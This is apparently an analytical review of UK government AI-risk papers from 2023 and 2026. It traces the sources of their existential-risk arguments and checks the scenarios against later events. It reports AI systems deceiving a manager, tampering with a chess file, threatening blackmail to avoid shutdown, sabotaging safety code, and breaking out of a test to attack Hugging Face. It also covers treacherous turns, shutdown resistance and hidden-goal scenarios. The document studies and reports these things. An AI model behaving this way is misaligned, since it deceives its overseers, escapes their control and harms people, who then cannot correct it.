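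The risk of **misalignment** is that a self-improving system that can act in the physical world without oversight pursues the goal it was given in a way that harms people, and they cannot correct it or switch it off. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the core of this risk in 1960, when he warned that if people give a purpose to a machine they cannot interfere with, they had better be sure it is the purpose they really want.

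Hendrycks and colleagues call one modern form of the problem "proxy gaming". Developers often cannot measure exactly what they want, so they give the system an approximate goal, which it may meet without doing what they wanted. For example, in 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The AI found a spot where it could hit three targets over and over. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored more than it would have by following the course.

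GO-Science set a higher bar for this route than its sources did, because it specified a self-improving system. Von Wendt and colleagues assume that an AI could become uncontrollable without matching people at most tasks, so long as it was good enough at hacking or manipulation. Hendrycks and colleagues rest their argument about power-seeking on three premises, and they credit much of that argument to work by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who first set it out in 2021:

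1. There will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. Imperfectly controlled agents will probably be easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and still attractive to use.
3. Some of these agents will deliberately seek power over people.

An AI that never improved itself could satisfy all three. GO-Science described only a system that pursues the goal "it is set", whereas Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about systems that acquire goals nobody gave them.

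GO-Science altered the **single point of failure** route the most. In its version, intense competition gives one company a technical edge, until its model controls many key systems or underlies the models that control them. Those systems then fail in unexpected ways. Von Wendt and colleagues also start with one company or state gaining a decisive advantage, but in their version the winner dominates the world and locks in its own values, or its AI gradually takes over from the people nominally in charge. Bostrom had described a similar outcome at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

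Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase "single points of failure" only in engineering advice, saying that developers should build in redundancy so that one failed component cannot cause a disaster. The idea that everyone's systems might fail together because they share a supplier comes from computer security. In 2003 Dan Geer and six colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance had left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks. In 2021 a large group at Stanford applied similar reasoning to AI, warning that every system built on a foundation model inherits its defects.

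GO-Science seems to have combined the safety researchers' idea that competition makes a flaw more likely with the security engineers' idea that dominance spreads a flaw to everyone. Of all the report's changes, this comes closest to a new combination.

The change also removed the case of a company or government using AI to hold power permanently, which none of the three routes covers. GO-Science's definition of existential risk, "human extinction or societal collapse", leaves it out as well, although Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 expert survey, 23.5% of experts put the centralisation of power among their top three concerns for the years to 2030. Only weapons and cyberattacks scored higher.

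**Overreliance.** GO-Science stayed closest to its sources on this risk. It described people who hand AI more control over critical systems until they are "irreversibly dependent on systems they don't fully understand". Von Wendt and colleagues describe people who understand their technology less and less as they depend on it more. They credit several earlier writers, including Paul Christiano (2019), whose *What failure looks like* is probably the best-known version among safety researchers. Christiano argued that AI would become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, while people gradually lost the ability to steer towards what they actually want.

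The idea is older than the field. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people who oversee automated plants lose the skills they need to take over when the automation fails. Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wrote in 1995 that people might drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted the passage in *Wired* in 2000, with some discomfort.

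GO-Science did not explain why people would come to rely on AI so heavily. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute it to competition. A company that keeps its staff loses to one that automates, so automation continues even if everybody would rather stop. If an explanation leaves out that pressure, overreliance looks like carelessness, which better guidance might fix.

Kasirzadeh, one of the report's advisers, soon published a fuller account of gradual catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" AI takeover with an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller disruptions build on one another until society crosses a critical threshold. We can't tell from the publication dates whether Kasirzadeh gave GO-Science the idea of the slow route, took something from the exercise, or did neither.

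### A citation that contradicts the passage

The reference to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen is puzzling. They argue that AI already in use can raise the chance of other catastrophes. For instance, an AI arms race could make a first strike between nuclear powers more likely, and social media algorithms that spread falsehoods could wreck the public response to a pandemic. They credit Liu and colleagues with earlier examples of how narrow AI might be enough to threaten humanity.

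None of this needs advanced AI, which was their main point. GO-Science, however, counted a model as a possible existential risk only if it had some control over important systems, such as weapons or finance. An algorithm that recommends videos has no such control. GO-Science allowed for indirect effects, such as a conflict that an AI's actions set off, but its condition still excludes most of the paths in the paper that GO-Science cited. Officials who relied on the passage would look for existential risk only in future systems.

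### Five capabilities and the off switch

GO-Science named five capabilities that could make an existential threat more likely:

- agency and autonomy
- the ability to evade shutdown or human oversight, including by copying itself
- the ability to cooperate with other highly capable AI systems
- situational awareness, such as knowing whether it is in testing or in use
- self-improvement

The report attributed the list to the experts it had consulted and gave no reference. The closest published match is probably *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues released in May 2023. That paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including situational awareness, self-proliferation and the ability to develop AI. Avin and Lewis Ho, who co-wrote it, are among the experts GO-Science thanked. Cooperation between AI systems is not one of the nine. Von Wendt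 and colleagues doubted that rival AIs would cooperate for long, because the strongest would have nothing to gain from the others.

In its item on situational awareness, GO-Science gave half a sentence to the example of a model that might act differently in training than in use, so that testers miss its harmful characteristics. This is one of the safety community's central fears. In 2014 Bostrom called the extreme case a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it.

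The report cited two technical papers from 2016 on shutdown. In one, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong imagined a robot that earns a reward for sorting boxes in a warehouse and a larger one for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a human switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A more capable system might learn to avoid the human. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some methods can learn without being influenced by such interruptions, and that others need only a small change to do so.

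Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would want to keep its off switch. In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose it believes its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a human who knows the true value will allow a good plan and stop a bad one.

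The robot benefits from the off switch because it is unsure what the human wants. If it were certain its plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting, and it would do better to act without asking if the human sometimes made mistakes.

Both papers assume that an ordinary goal can give a machine a reason to resist shutdown, and look for designs that remove that reason. GO-Science instead reported that experts disagreed about whether future models would develop a goal of avoiding shutdown, and about whether reliable shutdown systems were feasible. This accurately described its advisers' views but left out the argument that would help an official choose between them. Hendrycks and colleagues give that argument in one line, borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it no longer exists.

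The table sets out where each idea came from. "Earliest" means the earliest clear statement found, and older ones may well exist.

| Risk | Works GO-Science cited | Earliest clear statement found | What GO-Science altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Hendrycks and colleagues; von Wendt and colleagues | Wiener, 1960 | Specified a self-improving system; left out goals that nobody set |
| Single point of failure | The same two | Geer and colleagues, 2003 (software); Stanford group, 2021 (AI) | Replaced lasting domination with shared failure |
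| Overreliance | The same two | Kaczynski, 1995 | Left out the pressure of competition |
| Resistance to shutdown | Orseau and Armstrong; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Omohundro, 2008 | Treated the motive as an open question |
| Good behaviour only in tests | None in this passage | Bostrom, 2014 | Reduced it to an example |
| Present-day AI that worsens other existential risks | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Liu and colleagues, 2018 | Largely excluded it |
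| Malicious use | None for the category | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | Gave it no existential route of its own |
| Biased decisions | Bender, Gebru and colleagues | Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996 | Very little |
| Job loss | None for the category | Keynes, 1930 | Made it a whole scenario |
| Public concern that reduces benefits | None | None found in safety writing | Added it |

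### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

GO-Science concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. It added that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely, because AI systems would have to outpace safeguards, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

A minister can learn little from either statement. A government can fail to rule something out simply because nobody has studied it. The phrase "many experts" gives no number, and GO-Science did not report how many of its advisers thought the threat serious. At least some of them did, since Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had all signed a May 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

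The summary's use of "highly unlikely" for the sceptics' view could also mislead readers. At the back of the paper, GO-Science printed the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, on which "highly unlikely" means 10–20%. On that scale, the sceptics' estimate would be alarmingly high. Even the philosopher Toby Ord, who is among those most worried about existential risk, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century at one in ten, according to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. GO-Science probably meant the phrase in its everyday sense, since the main text uses "very low likelihood" instead. But busy people often read only the summary, and this one's intended readers may well know the yardstick.

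The summary also differs from the main text on causes. It lists AI that is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled", while the equivalent sentence in the main text leaves out misuse. None of the three routes involves anyone trying to kill large numbers of people, although Hendrycks and colleagues begin their catalogue with bioterrorism.

It also matters which experts GO-Science had in mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI specialists, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", safety researchers' name for Omohundro's argument about resources and self-protection. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about such concepts. They may still be right, since people may reasonably ignore a literature if they reject its starting point. One respondent objected that the current approach "does not lead to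 general AI at all".

Journalists and politicians could each emphasise the part of the report they preferred. City AM's *No10* opened by saying that the government could not rule out an existential threat. In the speech that launched the papers, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said people did not need to lose sleep over that risk, as The Independent's *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?* reported. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the press that the UK was the first country to "formally summarise the risks" of AI. Judging by the sources, "summarise" was accurate, because others had already described the risks in the report.

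### Distraction or understatement?

Critics from AI ethics objected that governments were discussing extinction too much. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* in August 2023 that such talk drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as wrongful arrests. GO-Science cited their article. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) makes the same complaint about the UK summit. It calls the research behind claims of catastrophe "scant and broadly disputed" and objects that the claims had nevertheless gained wide influence on policy.

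The summit's origins give the critics some support. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak in the same month they signed the extinction statement. They discussed existential risk and argued that the UK could lead an international summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Sunak's government also turned its new AI taskforce towards safety and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

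The GO-Science paper is harder to fault for a preoccupation with existential risk. Existential risk features in only one of its five scenarios, although it takes up 11 of the 20 numbered paragraphs in the chapter on risks. GO-Science kept the paper's treatment of present harms short, explaining that other publications already covered them well. When it wrote up the scenarios in full, it recommended three "low regret" areas for action: reducing bias, improving AI skills and strengthening international collaboration. None of these is mainly about extinction, and the first is what the critics wanted.

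GO-Science also answered the objection directly, arguing that work on today's harms is good preparation for some future ones and that focusing on unpredictable risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be "inefficient". This is a good reply where two problems share a remedy. For example, requiring outsiders to inspect a model before release could help with both bias and loss of control. The reply doesn't work where the remedies differ, and someone still has to decide how to divide the money between them. A bias test relies on a model behaving the same way in the test as in use, so it offers little protection against a system that can detect tests.

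Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments to test whether reading about existential risk from AI distracts people from current harms. Readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms, according to a review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). As the review notes, this leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. Ministers have limited time and money, and may be easier to distract than the public. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the distraction argument in detail, but even a sound version would show only that governments talk about extinction too much, not that the risk is small.

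The opposite complaint is that officials were too calm. According to *Taking control* (2023), a policy proposal from the same month, even an "adequate" summit would require everyone present to acknowledge that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk, and to agree in principle to limit further scaling. The proposal was about the summit, not GO-Science's paper, but the paper's wording, "insufficient evidence to rule out", falls well short of that acknowledgement.

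Much of this disagreement is about who has to prove what. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to show that a system will be safe before they train it. They compare training without such proof to Russian roulette, where nobody needs evidence that the gun is loaded before refusing to play. By that standard, being unable to rule out extinction is reason enough to stop. GO-Science responded to this uncertainty by calling for more to be learned early, so that governments could make good decisions "without overly restricting the potential benefits". It suggested milder measures, such as requiring companies to report large training runs and carry out safety assessments.

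The alterations in the table partly support the second complaint. GO-Science specified self-improvement, dropped the pressure of competition and left out permanent domination, and each change makes catastrophe look less likely or easier to avoid. It also left out the conclusion of *Paths to failure*, that humanity's only hope may be not to build certain technologies. That omission is easy to defend, since von Wendt and colleagues called their map "preliminary and very likely incomplete". Leaving out the arguments for each route is harder to defend, because officials had to judge how seriously to take it without the main reasons for believing in it.

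In the 2023 forum post *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" Discussion Paper*, a reader from the AI safety community called the government's papers "a pretty good primer on AI risk", but admitted not having read all of them.

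## What did the UK change in 2026, and how do its scenarios compare with events?

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science rewrote its AI scenarios around much more capable systems and restored several arguments about catastrophe it had left out in 2023. In one of the new scenarios, a misaligned AI system controls critical systems by 2030. The Office probably still set its range too low, because by November 2026 AI had already passed part of the weakest scenario for 2030.

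### Five futures with three levels of AI

In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows after 2028 because chips, good training data and current model designs all reach limits. AI writes nearly all code in 2030, but people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. A fall in AI company valuations in 2028 slows economic growth without causing a recession. Most employers restrict what AI agents can do unsupervised, and job losses fall mainly on junior staff. Before elections, hostile states use AI agents to hold persuasive conversations with voters.

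The AI in "Open Frontier" is about equally capable, but conflict in East Asia has cut the supply of chips. Businesses turn to open-weight models that need less computing power, and Chinese models become the standard choice outside the US and Europe. Attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then coordinate in vast numbers, gather resources and evade shutdown.

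In "Augmented Growth", AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. Employers keep people in charge of most work, and unemployment stays stable. Dangerous incidents earlier in the decade have pushed allied governments to agree on safety standards, but they struggle to confirm that everyone complies. GO-Science suggests the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year.

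"Transformation Economy" has the same AI, but employers use it mainly to replace people, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. People who lost their wages spend less, which cancels almost all the growth AI would otherwise have brought. Two American companies supply the leading systems, and open-weight models are about 18 months behind.

In "Take-Off", AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task. The US government uses each new system first, its Five Eyes allies get limited access some months later, and the public waits longer. The leading system has picked up goals that nobody intended during training, including resisting human control. It hides these goals and sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. People dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing a race with China.

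The table gives the 2026 scores, with the 2023 score of the closest earlier scenario in brackets. GO-Science did not score job displacement separately in 2023.

| 2026 scenario (2023 predecessor) | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 (1) | 3 (1) | 4 (4) | 1 (2) | 1 | 3 (3) |
| Open Frontier (AI "Wild West") | 1 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 3 | 2 (2) |
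| Augmented Growth (none) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 3 (4) | 1 (1) | 4 (5) | 5 (3) | 4 | 1 (1) |
| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | 5 (5) | 2 (1) | 1 (4) | 4 (5) | 5 | 1 (2) |

Using the same AI in two scenarios was a good idea. Nearly identical technology leads to stable employment in "Augmented Growth" and recession-level unemployment in "Transformation Economy", so the technology can't explain the difference. But ownership, employers' choices and international cooperation also differ between the scenarios, and the comparison doesn't show which of them matters most.

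The capability scores are easy to misread because the scale spans what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, and that whole range has moved up since 2023. GO-Science cut the score from 3 in "AI 'Wild West'" to 1 in "Open Frontier", but the newer scenario has much stronger AI. In 2023 a 3 meant convincing fake video and cloned voices, whereas in 2026 a 1 means AI that can run a hacking campaign for weeks. Even Global Government Forum, a specialist outlet, wrongly described each axis as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

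### What the comparison table explains, and what it leaves out

The Government Office for Science explains the main revisions in a table in Annex C of the 2026 report. It combined the scenarios "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" into "Take-Off" because they overlapped, and filled the vacant place with "Augmented Growth".

The merger changed more than Annex C suggests. In the 2023 scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers released the dangerous agents. In "Take-Off", the notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. Uncontrolled agents built on such models now appear in "Open Frontier", where AI has the lowest capability score. Officials can therefore test a plan against uncontrolled agents in a world where AI progress has slowed. In the 2023 set, such agents appeared only in a scenario with the top capability score.

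The largest change is to the safety score of the old "Knife's Edge" scenario, which GO-Science cut from 4 to 1. It explains that a 1 reflects the scenario's themes more accurately and matches the score of the scenario that "Knife's Edge" absorbed. The 4 made some sense as a measure of whether the system had passed the agreed checks, which it had, but a 1 makes more sense if the score measures whether people can control the system.

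The 2026 version changed the story as well as the score. In the 2023 version, neither the characters nor the reader knew whether the system was hiding anything. Readers of the 2026 version know that the system is misaligned, but the characters don't. This makes the risk clearer to officials new to the subject, but the older version was arguably better practice for a real decision, since ministers would have to act without knowing whether the system was hiding something.

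GO-Science also renamed the "Safety" factor "Security", saying only that it had changed some titles to make their context clearer. The government had made the same change to its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, when it said the renamed body would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The factor also moved away from bias. It now covers alignment, control, malicious use and interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), and its evidence doesn't discuss biased decisions, although GO-Science had listed bias among its "low regret" areas for action in the first edition. The old name remains in a few places, including the explanation of the scoring scale.

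Annex C gives access in "Slow Burn" a score of 2, but the scenario itself gives it a 3. Annex C also omits four changes. Capability and security each fell by a point between "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Transformation Economy". Between "Knife's Edge" and "Take-Off", access rose from 1 to 2 and adoption fell from 5 to 4. The fall in adoption is the hardest to understand, because in "Take-Off" AI runs critical systems and replaces workers on a large scale. The scenario mentions a shortage of computing power, which may be the reason.

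### Who supplied the evidence on security?

In 2023 the UK government cited no source for its main list of risks. In 2026 the Government Office for Science cited 22 works in its evidence on security. The parts on alignment and control cite 18 of them. Of those 18, 17 come from AI companies or AI safety researchers, and the other is the International AI Safety Report. Anthropic staff wrote or co-wrote eight of the 22.

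Much of this research is experimental, and little of it existed when GO-Science wrote the first edition:

- Apollo Research put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio and gave it an insider tip. Under pressure to improve its results, the model often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager.
- Palisade Research told AI models to beat a powerful chess program. Some of them altered the file that recorded the position instead of playing better moves.
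- Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional company, where they could learn that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair.
- In another Anthropic study, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks in training went on to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research.

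The last experiment is the closest to "Take-Off", because the bad behaviour arose from training without anyone asking for it. All four experiments show that AI systems can deceive or cheat, but researchers designed most of the situations to tempt them, so the results don't show how often they would do so in ordinary use. None of the experiments shows a system pursuing a stable hidden goal for years, as the one in "Take-Off" does.

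GO-Science used this literature to fill some of the gaps in its 2023 report. The 2026 edition includes a version of Omohundro's argument about seeking power and resources. The works it cites for this include a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most goals favour keeping options open in a broad class of simple environments. "Take-Off" also includes goals that nobody set and competition that makes people ignore warnings, both missing from the 2023 account of misalignment. GO-Science strengthened its headline finding too, from "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat in 2023 to a warning in 2026 that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention".

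Relying on companies for evidence is partly unavoidable. For example, GO-Science reports Anthropic's finding that AI had automated 80–90% of a Chinese cyber-espionage campaign. Anthropic could see how the attackers used its model, and hardly anyone outside the company could have made this estimate. But a company that sells AI may benefit from showing that its product is powerful and its staff are vigilant. In 2023 the UK government warned that commercial incentives were likely to influence what industry figures said, but the 2026 evidence on security has no such warning.

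Safety organisations have interests as well. The Government Office for Science says that investment in AI capabilities may be over 100 times investment in alignment research. Its source is an article by Apart Research, a non-profit that runs safety research programmes. Judging by the web address in the reference list, the article is about how AI safety "needs to scale". The ratio may well be about right, but a government could have made its own estimate.

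The security evidence contains very little that only a government could have known. The clearest official source is the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment of how AI will affect cyber threats up to 2027. The AI Security Institute collected original data on more than 1,000 public tools that let AI systems act on other software, but GO-Science put this data under adoption. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new finance tools increasingly allowed AI to transfer assets and make trades, not just read data. This evidence is useful, but the institute had already published it in 2025.

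### Did "Take-Off" borrow its plot from AI 2027?

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence. "Take-Off" resembles it closely. In both, AI speeds up AI research until the leading American system is far more capable than people. The system hides unintended goals that it acquired in training. The US government enters a partnership with the AI industry, China brings its own AI sector under state control, and fear of losing the race leads people to discount the danger. Both stories include a leaked memo about the system's behaviour.

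The reference list for the 2026 scenarios doesn't include *AI 2027*. That is weak evidence either way, since GO-Science cites sources for its background evidence but not in the scenario stories. *AI 2027* was so widely read that it would be surprising if nobody involved in the project had read it.

But most of the shared elements had appeared before April 2025. GO-Science's "Knife's Edge", from October 2023, described a system that might deceive its evaluators and improve itself while countries joined a "dash for AI". In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted a government-led AI project and used the phrase "drop-in remote worker". "Take-Off" uses almost the same phrase, in quotation marks. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI might compress many decades of progress in biology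 into a few years, and "Take-Off" has a similar line about science as a whole. Neither essay is in the reference list.

"Take-Off" could have drawn on ideas that were common in AI companies and the safety community without following any one source. Either way, its main plot was not new in June 2026.

The scenarios also differ in timing, with superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027 in *AI 2027* and the breakthrough coming in 2029 in "Take-Off". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings, one in which the AI kills almost everyone and another in which people regain control but a small group holds enormous power. GO-Science's scenario ends with the AI in control of critical systems and mentions an existential threat only as an extreme possibility for the 2030s. It also describes what happens to jobs and influence in a country that owns neither of the leading systems, which *AI 2027*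 mostly leaves out.

A citation would still have helped. Kokotajlo and colleagues published the forecasts behind their timeline, and other researchers criticised those forecasts in detail. An official who knew of the connection could use that debate to judge how plausible "Take-Off" is.

### The 2023 scenarios: right about the agents, wrong about when

Events have overtaken a scenario for 2030 only if its picture of 2030 is already false and could not become true again unless some development were reversed. A scenario hasn't failed in 2026 just because the events it describes haven't happened yet.

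"AI Disappoints" meets that test on capability. In the scenario, AI still struggles with multi-step tasks in 2030, but by February 2026 leading models were completing 12-hour software tasks about half the time. Investors have not yet moved their money elsewhere either, and the Government Office for Science reports that outside funding for AI companies rose by over 200% in 2025. Investors could still lose interest before 2030, but AI systems are very unlikely to lose the ability to carry out long tasks.

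Capable agents arrived sooner than in any of the five scenarios. Companies with closed models built the first widely useful ones, whereas in "Unpredictable Advanced AI" open-source developers build capable agents in the late 2020s. Anthropic released Claude Code, which writes and runs software, in February 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent that July. Open-source developers had tried earlier, with programs such as AutoGPT, but the UK government noted in 2023 that AutoGPT often got stuck in a loop.

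The open-source origin appeared in only one of the five scenarios, and most of the experts consulted for the paper did not expect open-source models to catch up with the leading companies, so it would be unfair to call it a failed forecast. The experts reasoned that the companies had more money, data and computing power, and they were right about agents. It is fairer to criticise the timing, because none of the five scenarios let an official test a plan against capable agents in 2025 or 2026.

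Other parts of the 2023 set have matched events more closely. In "AI 'Wild West'", authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, in GO-Science's later account, ended America's uncontested lead. In "Knife's Edge", evaluators can't tell whether a system is concealing something. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. This does not mean that the models have hidden goals, but evaluators already face the problem the scenario describes, about three years before the date in which it is set.

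### Has AI already passed the weakest 2026 scenarios?

In both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI in 2030 still has limited ability to produce novel insights. The Government Office for Science lists software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as the fields where AI outperforms experts. The Office adds mathematics only in the middle pair of scenarios.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. An earlier sign of this came in May, before GO-Science published, when an OpenAI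 model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

GO-Science has a reasonable defence. It distinguishes fields where a computer can check an answer from those where it can't, and warns that progress may not transfer from one to the other. Mathematics is the best example of a checkable field, so AI could prove famous theorems and still be poor at choosing a business strategy or designing a laboratory experiment. Alpöge also guided the approach for much of the work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, a picture close to the "Slow Burn" scenario.

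The defence holds for part of the two scenarios, but not for their description of mathematics. The coding ability they describe for 2030 also looks low by GO-Science's own evidence. In Annex A, which summarises the three levels of AI, the weakest systems complete technical tasks that would take an experienced person days. But GO-Science's introduction cites an April 2026 article by the research group Epoch AI on early signs of AI completing tasks that take weeks. The article's title says that AI "can already do" some of them. "Some" is an important qualification, but the lowest plausible outcome for 2030 should not be below what AI could sometimes do two months before GO-Science published the scenarios.

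Fast progress in 2026 doesn't rule out a slowdown, because both scenarios place one only after 2028. However, the level from which AI would slow down has changed. The limited adoption and modest job losses in "Slow Burn" are still possible, because employers may hesitate to use even very capable systems.

"Take-Off" is not due until 2029, but one of its mechanisms has begun to appear. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. In the scenario, AI automates that research and each improvement speeds up the next. A doubling at one company is evidence that this could happen, but the speed-up could also level off as chips or data run short, as they do in "Augmented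 Growth".

### A break-in one month after publication

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test was scored.

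GO-Science had published "Open Frontier" a month earlier. Its rogue systems also coordinate in large numbers and act outside their operators' control, and it lists a chain of failures among many agents as one cause. The incident also resembles the 2023 scenario, in which agents seize other people's data and computing power because they put their task first. GO-Science had given officials a useful warning in both scenarios.

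The scenario goes further than the incident did, since its rogue systems gather resources, evade shutdown and become more capable over time, whereas the agents METR describes had a much narrower aim. GO-Science also linked the danger to open-weight models, but these agents belonged to a leading company that was testing them. Controls on open-weight models based on "Open Frontier" would have done nothing to prevent the July break-in. Rules on how companies contain their own tests would have been more relevant, but none of the five scenarios is about a failure to contain a test.

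### Open-weight models and unemployment

The gap between open and closed models has hardly changed. The Government Office for Science put it at around three months, using an Epoch AI estimate from 2025. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) also puts the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

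So the evidence doesn't yet favour "Open Frontier", where the gap narrows significantly, or "Transformation Economy", where it grows to 18 months. Measuring the gap in months may also hide a change, because if the leading models were improving twice as fast as before, a three-month gap would represent as much progress as a six-month gap used to. GO-Science similarly says that a six-month lag matters less while progress is slow.

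The spread of Chinese models fits "Open Frontier" better. Companies in the United States are using them too, although the scenario does not have Chinese models as the default there. American start-ups and large companies are adopting them because they are cheap and easy to customise, according to a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

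Mass unemployment has not arrived, at least in the US, which leads in AI. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a workforce of roughly 170 million. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count excludes people they would have hired if not for AI.

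None of this counts against "Transformation Economy" or "Take-Off". Both are about Britain, and their large shifts in employment begin in 2029. All five scenarios suggest low unemployment until then.

### "Not predictions"

GO-Science has said of both editions that scenarios are not predictions, which answers many of the criticisms above. A good set should include futures that don't happen, because if all five had partly come true by 2026, the set would have been too narrow to prepare anyone for a surprise.

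Some statements in the 2026 report are predictions, although the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) cautions that its findings "should not be interpreted as predictions". GO-Science says that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" and that it expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated. The Global Government Forum reported the second point as something the government expects. The first is hard to read as anything but a prediction, and it has been correct so far.

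The reply also doesn't justify the ends of the scale. A capability score of 1 is a claim about the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, and evidence can show that the claim is wrong even if no one assigns probabilities to the scenarios. An official using "Slow Burn" today could easily fix this by keeping the cautious employers and limited job losses, but assuming that the AI those employers are reluctant to use can prove famous theorems.

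## What have intelligence and defence reports said about AI?

American intelligence analysts called existential risk from AI "real" in January 2017, nearly seven years before the UK's AI Safety Summit, but they gave it only half a sentence and did not explain it. Since then, American and British intelligence and defence officials have written much more about AI, mostly about how hostile states, criminals and terrorists might use it. British officials' 2023 forecasts about crime have held up well. But little in the public reports seems to depend on secret evidence, and the focus on attackers left a gap in their coverage of harm that AI causes without an attacker.

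### From one mention of AI to "runaway AI"

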